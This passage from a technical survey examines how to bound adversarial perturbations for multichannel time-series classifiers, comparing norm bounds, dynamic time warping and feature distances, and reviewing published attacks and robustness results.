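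The two shifted pulses contain the same five values as X in a different order, so they have the same mean (0.2), standard deviation (0.4) and all higher moments, such as skewness. The taller pulse has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

A bound of 0.5 is very loose for the feature distance because it exceeds the standard deviation of X. Only the shifted pulses would still fall within a bound of 0.05.

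Rescaling the data also changes the distance. Z-normalisation turns both X and the taller pulse into (−0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5, −0.5), so a norm ignores height on normalised data but not on raw data.

Belkhouja and colleagues describe DTW as invariant to shift and scaling. The pulse at the first step is an exception to shift invariance, and the taller pulse is an exception to scaling invariance unless they mean scaling of time.

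### How the task settles the question

Whether a distance gives the right verdict on these pulses depends on what the classifier is for:

| Task | One step later | Taller | At the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a gesture at any speed | same label | same label | same label |
| Detecting a delayed heartbeat | different label | same label | different label |
| Reading absolute load | same label | different label | same label |

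Suppose the pulse is a flick of the wrist. A later flick, a slower one and a more forceful one are all the same gesture. Of the two distances on sample values, DTW suits this task better because it includes the later pulse and slower ones such as (0,0,1,1,0). It leaves out the pulse at the first step, so the condition doesn't require a classifier to label that pulse correctly, though the classifier may still do so.

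Suppose each heartbeat window starts a fixed time after the previous beat, so that the position of the pulse shows whether the next beat is on time. The classifier should then detect the later pulse, but under DTW, detecting it counts as a fault. Reducing δ cannot help, because the DTW distance is already zero. Squared Euclidean distance treats all three pulses correctly, assuming that a taller pulse only reflects better contact with the electrode.

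Euclidean distance does worse when the window can start at any moment. In the regular rhythm (0,1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0,0), moving the third beat one step later gives a squared distance of 2. Starting the recording one step earlier moves all three beats and gives a squared distance of 6, so the harmless change counts as three times as large as the harmful one. The DTW distance is zero for both. A suitable distance for this task would ignore a shift of the whole rhythm but register a shift of one beat.

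Suppose that the signal comes from a strain gauge on a bridge, and the classifier must report vehicles above a weight limit of 1.2. Only the height of the pulse matters, not the time of the crossing. At δ = 0.5, Euclidean distance and DTW both include the taller pulse, which belongs to the other class. The feature distance with a bound of 0.05 correctly includes or excludes all three. z-normalisation would make the task impossible, because it removes the height that separates the classes.

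The height of the signal also appears to be informative on many multichannel benchmarks. In *Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series*, Shifaz, Pelletier and colleagues (2021) tested an ensemble of nearest-neighbour classifiers on 19 datasets with and without z-normalisation. The ensemble was more accurate on the raw data for 14 datasets, less accurate for four and equally accurate for one. This makes it harder to extend Dau and colleagues' belief that normalisation rarely does harm to multichannel signals.

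In real applications, the right invariances are often less obvious than in these examples. Oh, Wang and Wiens (2018), in *Learning to Exploit Invariances in Clinical Time-Series Data using Sequence Transformer Networks*, list seven kinds of change that a clinical classifier might have to ignore: changes in amplitude, offset, local speed, overall speed and starting point, and also missing data and noise. They expect the right combination to depend on the task and often to be unknown in advance. Their example of an offset is a difference in resting heart rate between patients. A classifier that looks for irregular rhythms should probably ignore this difference, while one that estimates a patient's risk of dying may need it.

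Oh and colleagues let a network learn how to shift, stretch and rescale each input before classifying it. They predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 admissions. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) rose from 0.838 to 0.851. This modest gain doesn't show which changes are safe to ignore, so it gives little help in choosing DIST.

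### Different invariances in different channels

Channels in the same window can need different treatment. In a bedside monitor that records an ECG and body temperature, the height of the ECG may vary with electrode contact, while the level of the temperature is the information the doctor wants. One way to accommodate this is to give each channel its own distance and bound:

$$\mathrm{DIST}_i(X_i, X'_i) \le \delta_i \quad \text{for every channel } i.$$

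The ECG could then have a distance that ignores height, and the temperature could have a tight norm bound. The network of Oh and colleagues lacks this flexibility because it applies the same learned transformation to all channels of an input.

Separate bounds still cannot describe a harmless change that mixes channels. If a wearable sensor rotates on the body, some of the forward acceleration appears in the sideways channel, so each channel may change a lot even though the wearer's movement hasn't. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, treats such rotations as natural disturbances and notes that the total acceleration across the three axes generally stays the same. For motion gestures, *Efficient Measuring of Congruence on High Dimensional Time Series* (2018) considers invariance to rotation, translation and mirroring as important as invariance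 to time warping.

A distance that ignores all rotation puts standing and lying down close together, so it is unsuitable for a classifier that uses gravity to tell them apart. Activity recognition may therefore need a distance that ignores rotation about the vertical axis but registers a tilt, even though both changes appear in the same three channels.

### When one channel shifts relative to another

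Changes in timing raise a similar problem. A classifier might have to identify the direction of flow in a pipe from two pressure sensors placed along it. If the first sensor records (0,1,0,0,0) and the second (0,0,0,1,0), the pulse reached the first sensor earlier. Exchanging the two traces reverses the direction. The class depends only on the order of the pulses, so neither trace is informative on its own.

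*Generalizing Dynamic Time Warping to the Multi-Dimensional Case Requires an Adaptive Approach* (Shokoohi-Yekta, Hu and colleagues) compares two ways to apply DTW to several channels. Separate warping aligns each channel on its own and adds up the distances. Shared warping uses one alignment for all channels. In the pipe example, separate warping gives a distance of 0 between the two directions of flow, so the classifier must give both the same label. Shared warping gives a distance of 2, so the classifier may label them differently when δ = 0.5.

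In other tasks the relative shift is a nuisance. Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues describe cricket umpires who signal with both arms, one hand trailing slightly behind the other. A lag can also arise when the clocks in two devices drift apart. Separate warping ignores such lags, whereas shared warping counts them as differences.

They tested this choice on recordings of handwritten letters, for which shared warping worked better. When they delayed one of the two channels by a large enough amount, separate warping worked better, and the wrong choice could almost double the error rate. In a single channel, even a large delay made almost no difference to the DTW distance.

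The cricket data suggest that the right treatment can vary between pairs of channels within one dataset. When Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues used the x-axes of both wrists, separate warping had an error rate of 13% and shared warping 20%. With the y-axis of the right wrist and the x-axis of the left, the rates were 7% for separate warping and 4% for shared, a difference of only about nine of the 288 test signals. The right treatment may also vary by class. For example, a tennis player's wrists move together in a two-handed backhand but more independently in most other strokes.

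Shifaz and colleagues looked for the same effect with DTW and nine related measures on 23 datasets. The choice between separate and shared treatment made a statistically significant difference on five of them. On Handwriting, which has three accelerometer channels, DTW was 61% accurate with shared warping and 46% with separate warping, but at most 35% with any single channel. On BasicMotions, separate warping was slightly better (100% against 96%), and three of the six channels were each enough for 100% accuracy. Shifaz and colleagues suggest that shared warping helps when the class depends on how the channels interact.

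These results are indirect evidence about invariance. A distance can help a nearest-neighbour classifier by placing most signals near others of their class, yet still allow changes within δ that alter the true label. Belkhouja and colleagues tried both versions of DTW in their attack and found no major difference in how well it worked. That doesn't settle the choice either, because the attack may fool the network equally often under both versions but preserve the true label more often under one.

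### Why the demand applies only around recorded signals

Researchers impose the condition around the windows in a dataset rather than around every possible signal, because only a useless classifier could meet it everywhere.

The pulse X = (0,0,1,0,0) shows why, using squared Euclidean distance with δ = 0.5. Halving the pulse gives (0,0,0.5,0,0), and removing the rest gives a flat line. Each step has a distance of 0.25, so the classifier must give all three windows the same label and cannot detect whether a pulse is present. It must also give that label to the later pulse, (0,0,0,1,0), because (0,0,0.5,0.5,0) is exactly 0.5 from both pulses. This is true even though the later pulse is at a distance of 2 from X, outside its neighbourhood.

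The argument is general. If $X_0, X_1, \ldots, X_m$ is a chain in which each signal is within δ of the next, then

$$F(X_0) = F(X_1) = \cdots = F(X_m).$$

When readings can take any real value, such a chain connects any two windows, and reducing δ only makes it longer. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the result for $l_p$ norms by following the straight line between two signals with different labels. The label must change somewhere on the line, and every neighbourhood of that point, however small, contains more than one label. The chain argument also covers DTW, because DTW with squared differences never exceeds squared Euclidean distance, so consecutive windows in the chain are still close enough.

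The problem doesn't really go away when digital sensors produce readings in discrete steps. Izza and Marques-Silva note that δ must then be smaller than the smallest possible change, so the neighbourhood contains only the original input.

Restricting the demand to recorded windows avoids the contradiction if windows with different labels are far enough apart. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that two inputs with different labels can both have constant neighbourhoods of radius ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the neighbourhoods share a signal that would need both labels. In the heartbeat task, the Euclidean distance between X and the later pulse is √2 ≈ 1.41. A squared bound of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of about 0.71, so the neighbourhoods touch at (0,0,0.5,0.5,0). The bound gives the right result for the three pulses but is slightly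 too large for a dataset that contains both rhythms.

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can certify the robustness of a useful classifier. This is true if the certificate must cover every possible input. It doesn't invalidate a certificate for one recorded window, which covers only signals in that window's neighbourhood. Their result is a good reason not to treat a high share of certified test windows as a guarantee for all future ones.

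Leino and colleagues extend the guarantee with networks that can reject an input instead of labelling it. A rejection doesn't count as a conflicting label, so a band of rejected inputs at least ε wide separates the classes and breaks every chain. Ideally the band contains only signals that never occur in practice. But for a monitor that must label every window, rejections near real data may be as inconvenient as errors.

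Using a single δ for all windows is a simplification. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives an example with two pairs of points, each with one point from each class. The points are 0.2 apart in one pair and 1.1 apart in the other. The close pair limits the common radius to about 0.1, so a boundary only 0.1 from a point in the distant pair meets the requirement, even though there is room for a much wider margin.

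*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) instead lets the neighbourhood vary from point to point. A point's neighbourhood includes the signals that are closer to it, by a set factor, than to any point with the opposite label. This avoids choosing one δ, but the result still depends on DIST and on knowing where the other classes lie. AtrialFibrillation has only 15 training windows, so the nearest window of another class may seem far away only because nobody recorded a closer one.

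## The case for bounding sample values with a norm

Most experiments nevertheless use the same δ for every window and the simplest kind of distance, a norm, which measures how far the readings have moved and ignores their order in time. Researchers adopted norms from work on images, but there are good reasons to use them for signals too.

### Two norms and how they scale

Let P = X′ − X be the perturbation, an n by T matrix. Its $l_p$ norm treats the matrix as one long list of nT numbers:

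$$\|P\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |P_{i,t}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean distance between the two windows. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit only that entry counts:

$$\|P\|_\infty = \max_{i,t} |P_{i,t}|.$$

An $l_\infty$ bound of ε limits the change to each reading separately, whereas an $l_2$ bound limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can distribute among the readings in any way. Attacks on time series use these entry-by-entry norms rather than the other matrix norms in linear algebra that have similar symbols.

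The two norms are related by

$$\|P\|_\infty \le \|P\|_2 \le \sqrt{nT}\,\|P\|_\infty.$$

The upper limit applies when every reading changes by the full ε, as it usually does in the fast gradient sign method. An $l_\infty$ bound of 0.1 thus permits very different $l_2$ distances in the five datasets that Belkhouja and colleagues chose:

| Dataset | Readings (nT) | Largest $l_2$ change if $l_\infty$ ≤ 0.1 | Change per reading if an $l_2$ total of 1.34 is spread evenly |
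|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 180 | 1.34 | 0.100 |
| ERing | 260 | 1.61 | 0.083 |
| Epilepsy | 618 | 2.49 | 0.054 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 1,280 | 3.58 | 0.037 |
| Heartbeat | 24,705 | 15.7 | 0.009 |

The $l_2$ allowance is almost twelve times larger for Heartbeat than for RacketSports, but the signal's $l_2$ norm grows in the same proportion. The squared readings in a z-normalised channel add up to $T$, so the whole window has an $l_2$ norm of $\sqrt{nT}$, and an $l_\infty$ bound of 0.1 always limits the change to a tenth of that norm. A fixed $l_2$ bound gets stricter as windows get longer, at least for changes spread over the whole window. With that bound fixed at 1.34, an attacker who concentrates the change can still move a single reading by 1.34 standard deviations in any of these datasets.

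Neither norm makes the test equally hard on every dataset. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that the harm from an $l_\infty$ perturbation grows with the number of readings, so a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.1 is harder to achieve on Heartbeat, whose series have more readings, than on RacketSports.

Some researchers report the mean squared error (MSE), $\|P\|_2^2/(nT)$. Dividing by $nT$ removes the effect of window size. An $l_\infty$ bound of 0.1 keeps the MSE at or below 0.01.

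### Noise, projection and comparison

An $l_\infty$ neighbourhood exactly describes the signals that a sensor with a known error limit could report. If each reading may be wrong by up to ε, the sensor could report any signal within $l_\infty$ distance ε of the correct one, whether the error is a constant offset, a slow drift or a few isolated spikes. The $l_2$ norm suits random noise. If every reading contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the perturbation's $l_2$ norm is close to $\sigma\sqrt{nT}$, especially in large windows.

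Adversarial tests are useful even where the only threat is noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches for the fault directly, so if a strong attack finds nothing within ε, noise of that size is unlikely to cause an error.

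Norms also make attacks easy to compute. For an $l_\infty$ bound, the projection in PGD is just clipping. For an $l_2$ bound, it shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too large:

$$\Pi(X + P) = X + P \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|P\|_2}\Big).$$

Projection onto an $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ ball is exact and takes little more than one pass through the readings. If the loss is roughly linear near X, the most harmful step is the fast gradient sign step under $l_\infty$ and $\varepsilon\, G/\|G\|_2$ under $l_2$, where G is the gradient of the loss. Many other distances have neither a fast exact projection nor a simple formula for this step.

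A shared norm and bound let researchers compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers with fixed bounds, 8/255 in $l_\infty$ and 0.5 in $l_2$ for one set of small images, and ran the same four attacks on every network. The leading $l_\infty$ network classified 92.23% of the images correctly without an attack and 66.58% under the four attacks. The best additional attack lowered the second figure only to 66.56%, so it found very few adversarial examples that the four attacks had missed.

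Croce and colleagues used bounds that earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label would stay the same. Time series researchers have common datasets but have agreed less on bounds, and recent values of ε range from 0.1 to 0.4.

Most robustness certificates also use norms. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derives an $l_2$ radius from a classifier's behaviour under Gaussian noise, and *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* applies this approach to time series.

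### One bound for channels in different units

A single ε is easiest to justify when all channels measure the same quantity. Fink and colleagues used the same $l_\infty$ limit for each time step of both radiation monitors. Within that limit, they found a single perturbation of a real trace that suppressed the correct label, "channeling", in 16 consecutive overlapping windows.

With mixed units, the bound depends on an arbitrary choice. Converting a phone's acceleration readings from multiples of gravity to m/s² makes ε = 0.1 about ten times stricter for the accelerometer and leaves the limit on the gyroscope unchanged. Researchers therefore need a scale $s_i$ for each channel:

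$$\max_{i,t} \frac{|P_{i,t}|}{s_i} \le \varepsilon.$$

The $l_2$ version divides each entry by $s_i$ before squaring it. With either version, researchers can divide the channels by their scales, run an ordinary attack and convert the result back, so projection is still exact and still takes little computation.

Choosing $s_i$ is harder. The channel's standard deviation within the window is convenient because z-normalisation already uses it. But it is small when the wearer keeps still, so the limit may rule out changes as small as the sensor's own noise. A perturbation added after z-normalisation can also give a window that no recording would produce. The standard deviation over the whole training set gives every window the same limit in physical units. The sensor's noise level is the easiest scale to interpret in a test of noise, but researchers must know which sensor made the recording and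 how it was set up.

### The first attacks on time series networks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied these image methods to time series. They trained a residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, on each of 85 single-channel UCR datasets, then attacked the test windows with ε = 0.1, a value they chose heuristically, following work on images. The fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and its iterated form reduced it by 56.89%. On spectrographs of ham from two countries, the iterated attack lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%.

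The altered signals also reduced the accuracy of a second network, which the attack had not used, by 38.2% and 42.8%, so the weakness is not limited to one architecture.

Short windows were harder to attack, as the scaling of the norms would suggest. ItalyPowerDemand has 24 readings per window, and the attacks on an example from it needed ε of at least 0.3. An ε of 0.3 permits an $l_2$ distance of up to 1.47 on that dataset, less than the 2.24 that ε = 0.1 permits on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings with 500 readings each. Three of the six simulated datasets were also among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people had designed the classes to look different, so small perturbations were not enough to make the classifier confuse them.

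On FordA, the single-step attack became less effective at larger ε, while the iterated attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. Robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the single step had overshot the harmful signals.

### Penalties instead of bounds

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, used a norm without a fixed bound. They trained a network g to turn a signal, together with its gradient, into an adversarial example. Writing p(X) for the classifier's probabilities, the training minimises

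$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(X), X\big) + L_2\big(p(g(X)),\, r(p(X))\big),$$

where $L_2$ is a squared-error loss. The first term keeps the altered signal close to the original. The second pushes the classifier's output towards r(p(X)), a modified list of probabilities in which the target class comes first. To make this list, Karim and colleagues set the target's probability to 1.5 times the largest one and rescaled the list to add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third class is the target, the new list is 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The order of the other classes stays the same, which should require a smaller change to the signal than forcing the target's probability to 1.

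The attacks targeted a fully convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 42 single-channel datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no usable gradient, so the attacks on it used a surrogate. The black-box attacks also used a surrogate, trained only on the labels that the target returned. The attacks produced adversarial examples for every dataset, most of them from the white-box attack on the convolutional network.

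The number of adversarial examples found depended heavily on the target class. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found none for one target class, while the same three found nine, three and one for another.

Harford and colleagues extended the method to 18 multichannel datasets in 2020. The white-box attack on the convolutional network again produced the most adversarial examples, but many of the changes were large. The average MSE was above 0.01 in every dataset except HandMovementDirection, where it was 0.0065. In the other 17, therefore, at least some of the altered windows would break an $l_\infty$ bound of 0.1. On Epilepsy the MSE was 0.86, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.93 per reading.

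These results show that the attack works on multichannel signals, but they don't measure robust accuracy at any particular ε. The constant β, which Harford and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 0.00001, penalizes large changes without forbidding them. The success rates are also unclear, because the paper describes counting successes on half of each test set yet reports 223 adversarial examples for ArticularyWordRecognition, where half of the test set is 150 windows.

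*Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2021) presents a later version that uses a different kind of generator and covers 30 datasets. This version produced successful adversarial examples more often than the earlier method.

### Norm bounds in recent work

The value ε = 0.1 is still common. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks with seven attacks on six multichannel UEA datasets, and used 0.1 for every attack with an adjustable limit. The datasets' windows range from 260 readings in ERing to 7,182 in Cricket, so the same ε permits an $l_2$ change of up to 1.6 in ERing and 8.5 in Cricket.

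*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) applies the same limit to the 128 single-channel UCR datasets. Its PGD attack takes 1,000 steps of 0.0005, more than enough to reach the limit. The adversarial training used for comparison takes only 40 PGD steps. If those steps were the same size and started at the original window, they could cover only a fifth of the permitted distance. Using the same ε therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

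Wang and colleagues also developed a generator. They used it to attack a multichannel network on three datasets, with a second network judging whether the altered signals looked authentic. They report a higher success rate at a similar MSE, so their results, like those of Harford and colleagues, describe the average size of the changes and not a limit on the change to each reading.

GENADA, the generator that Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, returns to a strict $l_\infty$ bound. During training, the perturbation is

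$$P = \varepsilon \tanh(G(X)),$$

where G is now the generator. The tanh function only takes values between −1 and 1, so no reading can change by more than ε, and the function is smooth enough for training by gradients. When using the trained generator, Baronov and colleagues replaced tanh with the sign function, which moves every reading by exactly ε. An iterated version divides the change into several smaller steps.

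They tested bounds between 0.3 and 0.4 on three normalised single-channel datasets, each with two classes. Assuming the usual z-normalisation, the smallest of these bounds already permits a perturbation 30% as large as the signal in $l_2$ terms, three times the share allowed by ε = 0.1. The best result for each attack, as the share of predictions changed, was as follows for two of the three networks:

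| Dataset and network | Fast gradient sign method | Its iterated form | GENADA | Iterated GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

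The iterated gradient attack did best in six of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and a generator did best in the other three. GENADA's main advantage is its speed once trained. The comparison may also favor the generators, since each GENADA figure is the best result from several generator architectures.

The first row is another case where a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The iterated gradient attack changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's predictions on PowerCons, fewer than the single-step attack did, while iterated GENADA changed 67.4%.

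### Visible perturbations

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) object that a small norm doesn't make a change to a signal hard to notice. Standard attacks leave artefacts that people can see when the signal is plotted. To avoid these artefacts, Sokerin and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a signal has been attacked, and added its output to the attacker's objective. They trained it first on strong attacks, then reduced the attack strength by a fifth each time its accuracy exceeded 90%. They tested the attack on six single-channel datasets.

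Kocal and colleagues also found these perturbations easy to detect. Their detector, which looks for unusual frequencies, correctly classified 40 of 42 combinations of dataset and attack as fully attacked, but it raised a false alarm on unaltered data from BasicMotions.

The visibility of a perturbation matters if a person or a detector inspects the signal before anyone acts on the label. It matters less when judging whether the classifier is at fault. A jagged trace of someone walking still shows walking, and a good classifier should label it correctly even if an expert would notice the noise.

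Some harmful perturbations are smooth. Tiwari's *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* compares the effects of ordinary norm-based attacks and attacks restricted to certain frequencies on ECG and EEG classifiers. Changes between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage. A filter that removed only rapid fluctuations would therefore leave some of the most effective attacks intact.

### The problem of time shifts

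The main objection to norms is that a small shift in time can cause a large change in value. Consider a steady rhythm of two cycles a second, recorded 50 times a second and z-normalised. If the recording starts one reading (a fiftieth of a second) later, some readings change by about 0.35, more than three times an $l_\infty$ bound of 0.1. If three channels of 128 readings all follow this rhythm, the $l_2$ change is about 4.9, while the $l_\infty$ bound permits an $l_2$ change of at most 1.96. Only a rhythm slower than about one cycle every 1.8 seconds could shift by one reading and stay within the bound.

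Raising ε to 0.36 would admit the shift, but it would also admit every other perturbation of that size, and some of these might move the signal into another class. No ε can admit the shift and exclude an equally large change in shape, because the two have the same norm.

Defenders of norms reply that the neighbourhood need not contain every harmless change. As long as every signal inside it keeps its true label, any adversarial example found there is a real error by the classifier. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues go further, arguing that a classifier that fails under a norm bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

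An adversarial example that satisfies a norm bound provably satisfies a bound on some other distances too. DTW with squared differences never exceeds squared Euclidean distance, so every adversarial example within a squared Euclidean distance of δ is also within a DTW distance of δ. Similarly, an $l_\infty$ perturbation of at most ε changes a channel's mean and standard deviation by at most ε each, so an adversarial example within that norm bound also satisfies a bound of ε on those two features.

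Carlini and colleagues' argument is weaker when the realistic threat model excludes some of the perturbations that the norm bound allows. If the sensor's electronics smooth the signal, an attacker who can only influence the sensor cannot add a jagged perturbation. The classifier may therefore be safe from that attacker even if it fails the norm test.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Goodfellow and colleagues intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best defences trained directly for the chosen norm, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. A classifier that resists changes of 0.1 in each reading may still give a different label when the window starts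 a moment later.

Researchers can test for small time shifts separately. If the original recording extends beyond the window, they can start the window up to five readings earlier or later and run a norm-bounded attack on each of the 11 versions. This takes 11 times as long as a single attack, but it covers combinations of small shifts and small changes in value, and the projection remains exact.

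## The case for dynamic time warping

DTW is far less sensitive to small time shifts than a norm is. In the earlier example of a steady rhythm of two cycles a second, with three channels of 128 z-normalised readings, starting the recording one reading later gives a squared Euclidean distance of about 24 between the two windows. DTW can match each reading with the identical one a step away in the other window, so the windows differ only at their ends and the DTW distance is at most about 0.75.

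Supporters of DTW argue that the timing of human movements and heartbeats naturally varies. Shifaz and colleagues describe two ECGs taken from one patient at different times, which belong to the same class but do not line up step by step. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* gives a similar example, with two motion-capture recordings of one walking sequence. Belkhouja and colleagues add the Doppler effect, which changes a signal's frequency when its source moves. On this view, the neighbourhood should contain the same movement or heartbeat at other speeds. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses such a neighbourhood to certify anomaly detectors.

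Results on recorded data give this argument mixed support. In a two-dimensional map of the SC dataset that Belkhouja and colleagues drew, windows of the same class formed tighter groups under DTW than under Euclidean distance. On the Epilepsy dataset, however, a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training window under DTW was 56% accurate, compared with 95% for a convolutional network. Pasos Ruiz, Flynn and colleagues (2020), in *The great multivariate time series classification bake off*, compared classifiers on 26 multichannel datasets and found only four methods that were significantly more accurate than DTW.

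### The recursion and the alignment path

For two single-channel windows X and Z, an alignment path is a list of pairs (i, j), each of which matches step i of X with step j of Z. The path starts at (1, 1) and ends at (T, T). From one pair to the next, i or j or both go up by one. Every step of each window therefore has at least one partner, and the order of events never reverses. The cost of a path P is the sum of the squared differences along it, and DTW is the cost of the cheapest path:

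$$\mathrm{cost}_P(X,Z) = \sum_{(i,j)\in P} (X_i - Z_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{DTW}(X,Z) = \min_P \,\mathrm{cost}_P(X,Z).$$

Windows of three steps have 13 possible paths, and windows of ten steps have about 1.5 million. A recursion finds the cheapest one without listing them. Let $K_{i,j}$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of X with the first j steps of Z. The last pair must be (i, j), and the pair before it must be one of three neighbours, so

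$$K_{i,j} = (X_i - Z_j)^2 + \min\{K_{i-1,j},\; K_{i,j-1},\; K_{i-1,j-1}\}.$$

The recursion starts from $K_{0,0} = 0$ and treats every other entry with a zero index as infinite, which forces the path to begin at (1, 1). The bottom right entry, $K_{T,T}$, is the DTW distance. For A = (0,1,1,1) and C = (0,0,0,2), the entries are:

| | C₁ = 0 | C₂ = 0 | C₃ = 0 | C₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
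| **A₂ = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A₃ = 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A₄ = 1** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The distance is 3. One optimal path matches the single 0 in A with all three 0s in C, which adds nothing to the distance, then matches each of the three 1s with the 2, which adds 1 each time.

DTW does not penalize stretching time, so it may align events that are far apart. Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues warn that it could match one heartbeat with ten. Nearly everyone who uses DTW for classification therefore limits the path to a band around the diagonal, in which i and j differ by at most w steps. With w = 0, only the diagonal path remains, and DTW becomes squared Euclidean distance. A common choice for w is a tenth of the window length.

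For robustness, the band is a second bound alongside δ, and it is easy to interpret because it is measured in time steps. At 50 readings a second, w = 5 lets an event move by up to a tenth of a second. The pulses (0,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1,0) are two steps apart, and their DTW distance is 0 without a band. With w = 1 it is 2, the same as their squared Euclidean distance. A researcher who considers short delays harmless and long ones meaningful can set w to make that distinction, which δ alone cannot express.

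### One shared path or one path per channel

Shared and separate warping differ in where they take the minimum. Shared warping compares whole columns of the window and minimises once:

$$\mathrm{DTW}_{\text{shared}}(X,Z) = \min_P \sum_{(i,j)\in P}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} (X_{k,i} - Z_{k,j})^2.$$

Separate warping minimises for each channel k:

$$\mathrm{DTW}_{\text{separate}}(X,Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \min_{P_k} \sum_{(i,j)\in P_k} (X_{k,i} - Z_{k,j})^2.$$

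Under shared warping, two windows are at distance zero if they hold the same columns in the same order, even if some columns are repeated a different number of times. The whole movement may speed up or slow down, but events that coincide in two channels must still coincide. Separate warping drops this requirement, so it could not distinguish the two directions of flow in the pipe.

Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a bird call and a cricket umpire. They describe the call of a southern chestnut-tailed antbird with three coefficients computed from the sound. In a shorter repetition of the call, the peaks of all three coefficients move by the same amount, so one path fits them all. An umpire who signals a leg bye taps a raised knee with one hand, while the other hand may rest, rise or wave. The movements of the two wrists are only loosely connected, and Shokoohi-Yekta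 and colleagues expect separate warping to suit such data better. Separate warping can only correct the timing, though, so if the free hand waves in one recording and rests in the other, no alignment makes the two traces equal.

The channels' units matter in both forms, and in shared warping they also affect the path. A gyroscope channel with large values can determine the alignment almost alone and leave an accelerometer channel with small values badly matched. Shokoohi-Yekta and colleagues z-normalise each channel for this reason. Belkhouja and colleagues leave the channels unscaled, so they avoid comparing columns by their largest difference, which would take account of only one channel.

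The distance under separate warping is never larger than the distance under shared warping, because any shared path is also available to each channel separately, and a channel may have another path with a smaller distance. For the same δ, the neighbourhood under separate warping therefore contains the one under shared warping.

### The squared-Euclidean neighbourhood lies inside

A similar argument relates DTW to the norm. The diagonal path (1, 1), (2, 2), …, (T, T) satisfies all the rules, and its cost is the sum of squared differences between the windows at equal times. DTW is the minimum over all paths, so it cannot exceed the cost of this one:

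$$\mathrm{DTW}(X,X') \;\le\; \mathrm{cost}_{\text{diag}}(X,X') \;=\; \|X-X'\|_2^2.$$

If the squared Euclidean distance between two signals is at most δ, their DTW distance is also at most δ, so a signal's DTW neighbourhood contains its Euclidean neighbourhood. This holds for both multichannel forms of DTW and for any band, because every band includes the diagonal.

Lemire had stated this inequality for a family of norms in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008). Belkhouja and colleagues made it a theorem about adversarial examples and added that the containment is strict, so for any window the DTW neighbourhood contains signals that the Euclidean one does not. They count these extra signals as a strength because an attack limited by a norm can't reach them, but a larger neighbourhood can also contain more signals of another class.

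The containment is correct, but it is not always strict. Suppose X is flat, with every reading equal to c, as when a phone lies on a table. Each reading of X′ must match at least one reading of X, and all of those equal c. Every path therefore costs at least as much as the diagonal, so the two distances are equal for every X′, which Lemire had also proved. In their proof, Belkhouja and colleagues call it absurd that the diagonal could be the best path to every other signal, but this is true when X is flat.

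The theorem covers all windows with more than one step, but windows of two steps are another exception. Every path contains (1, 1) and (2, 2), and any further pair can only add to the cost.

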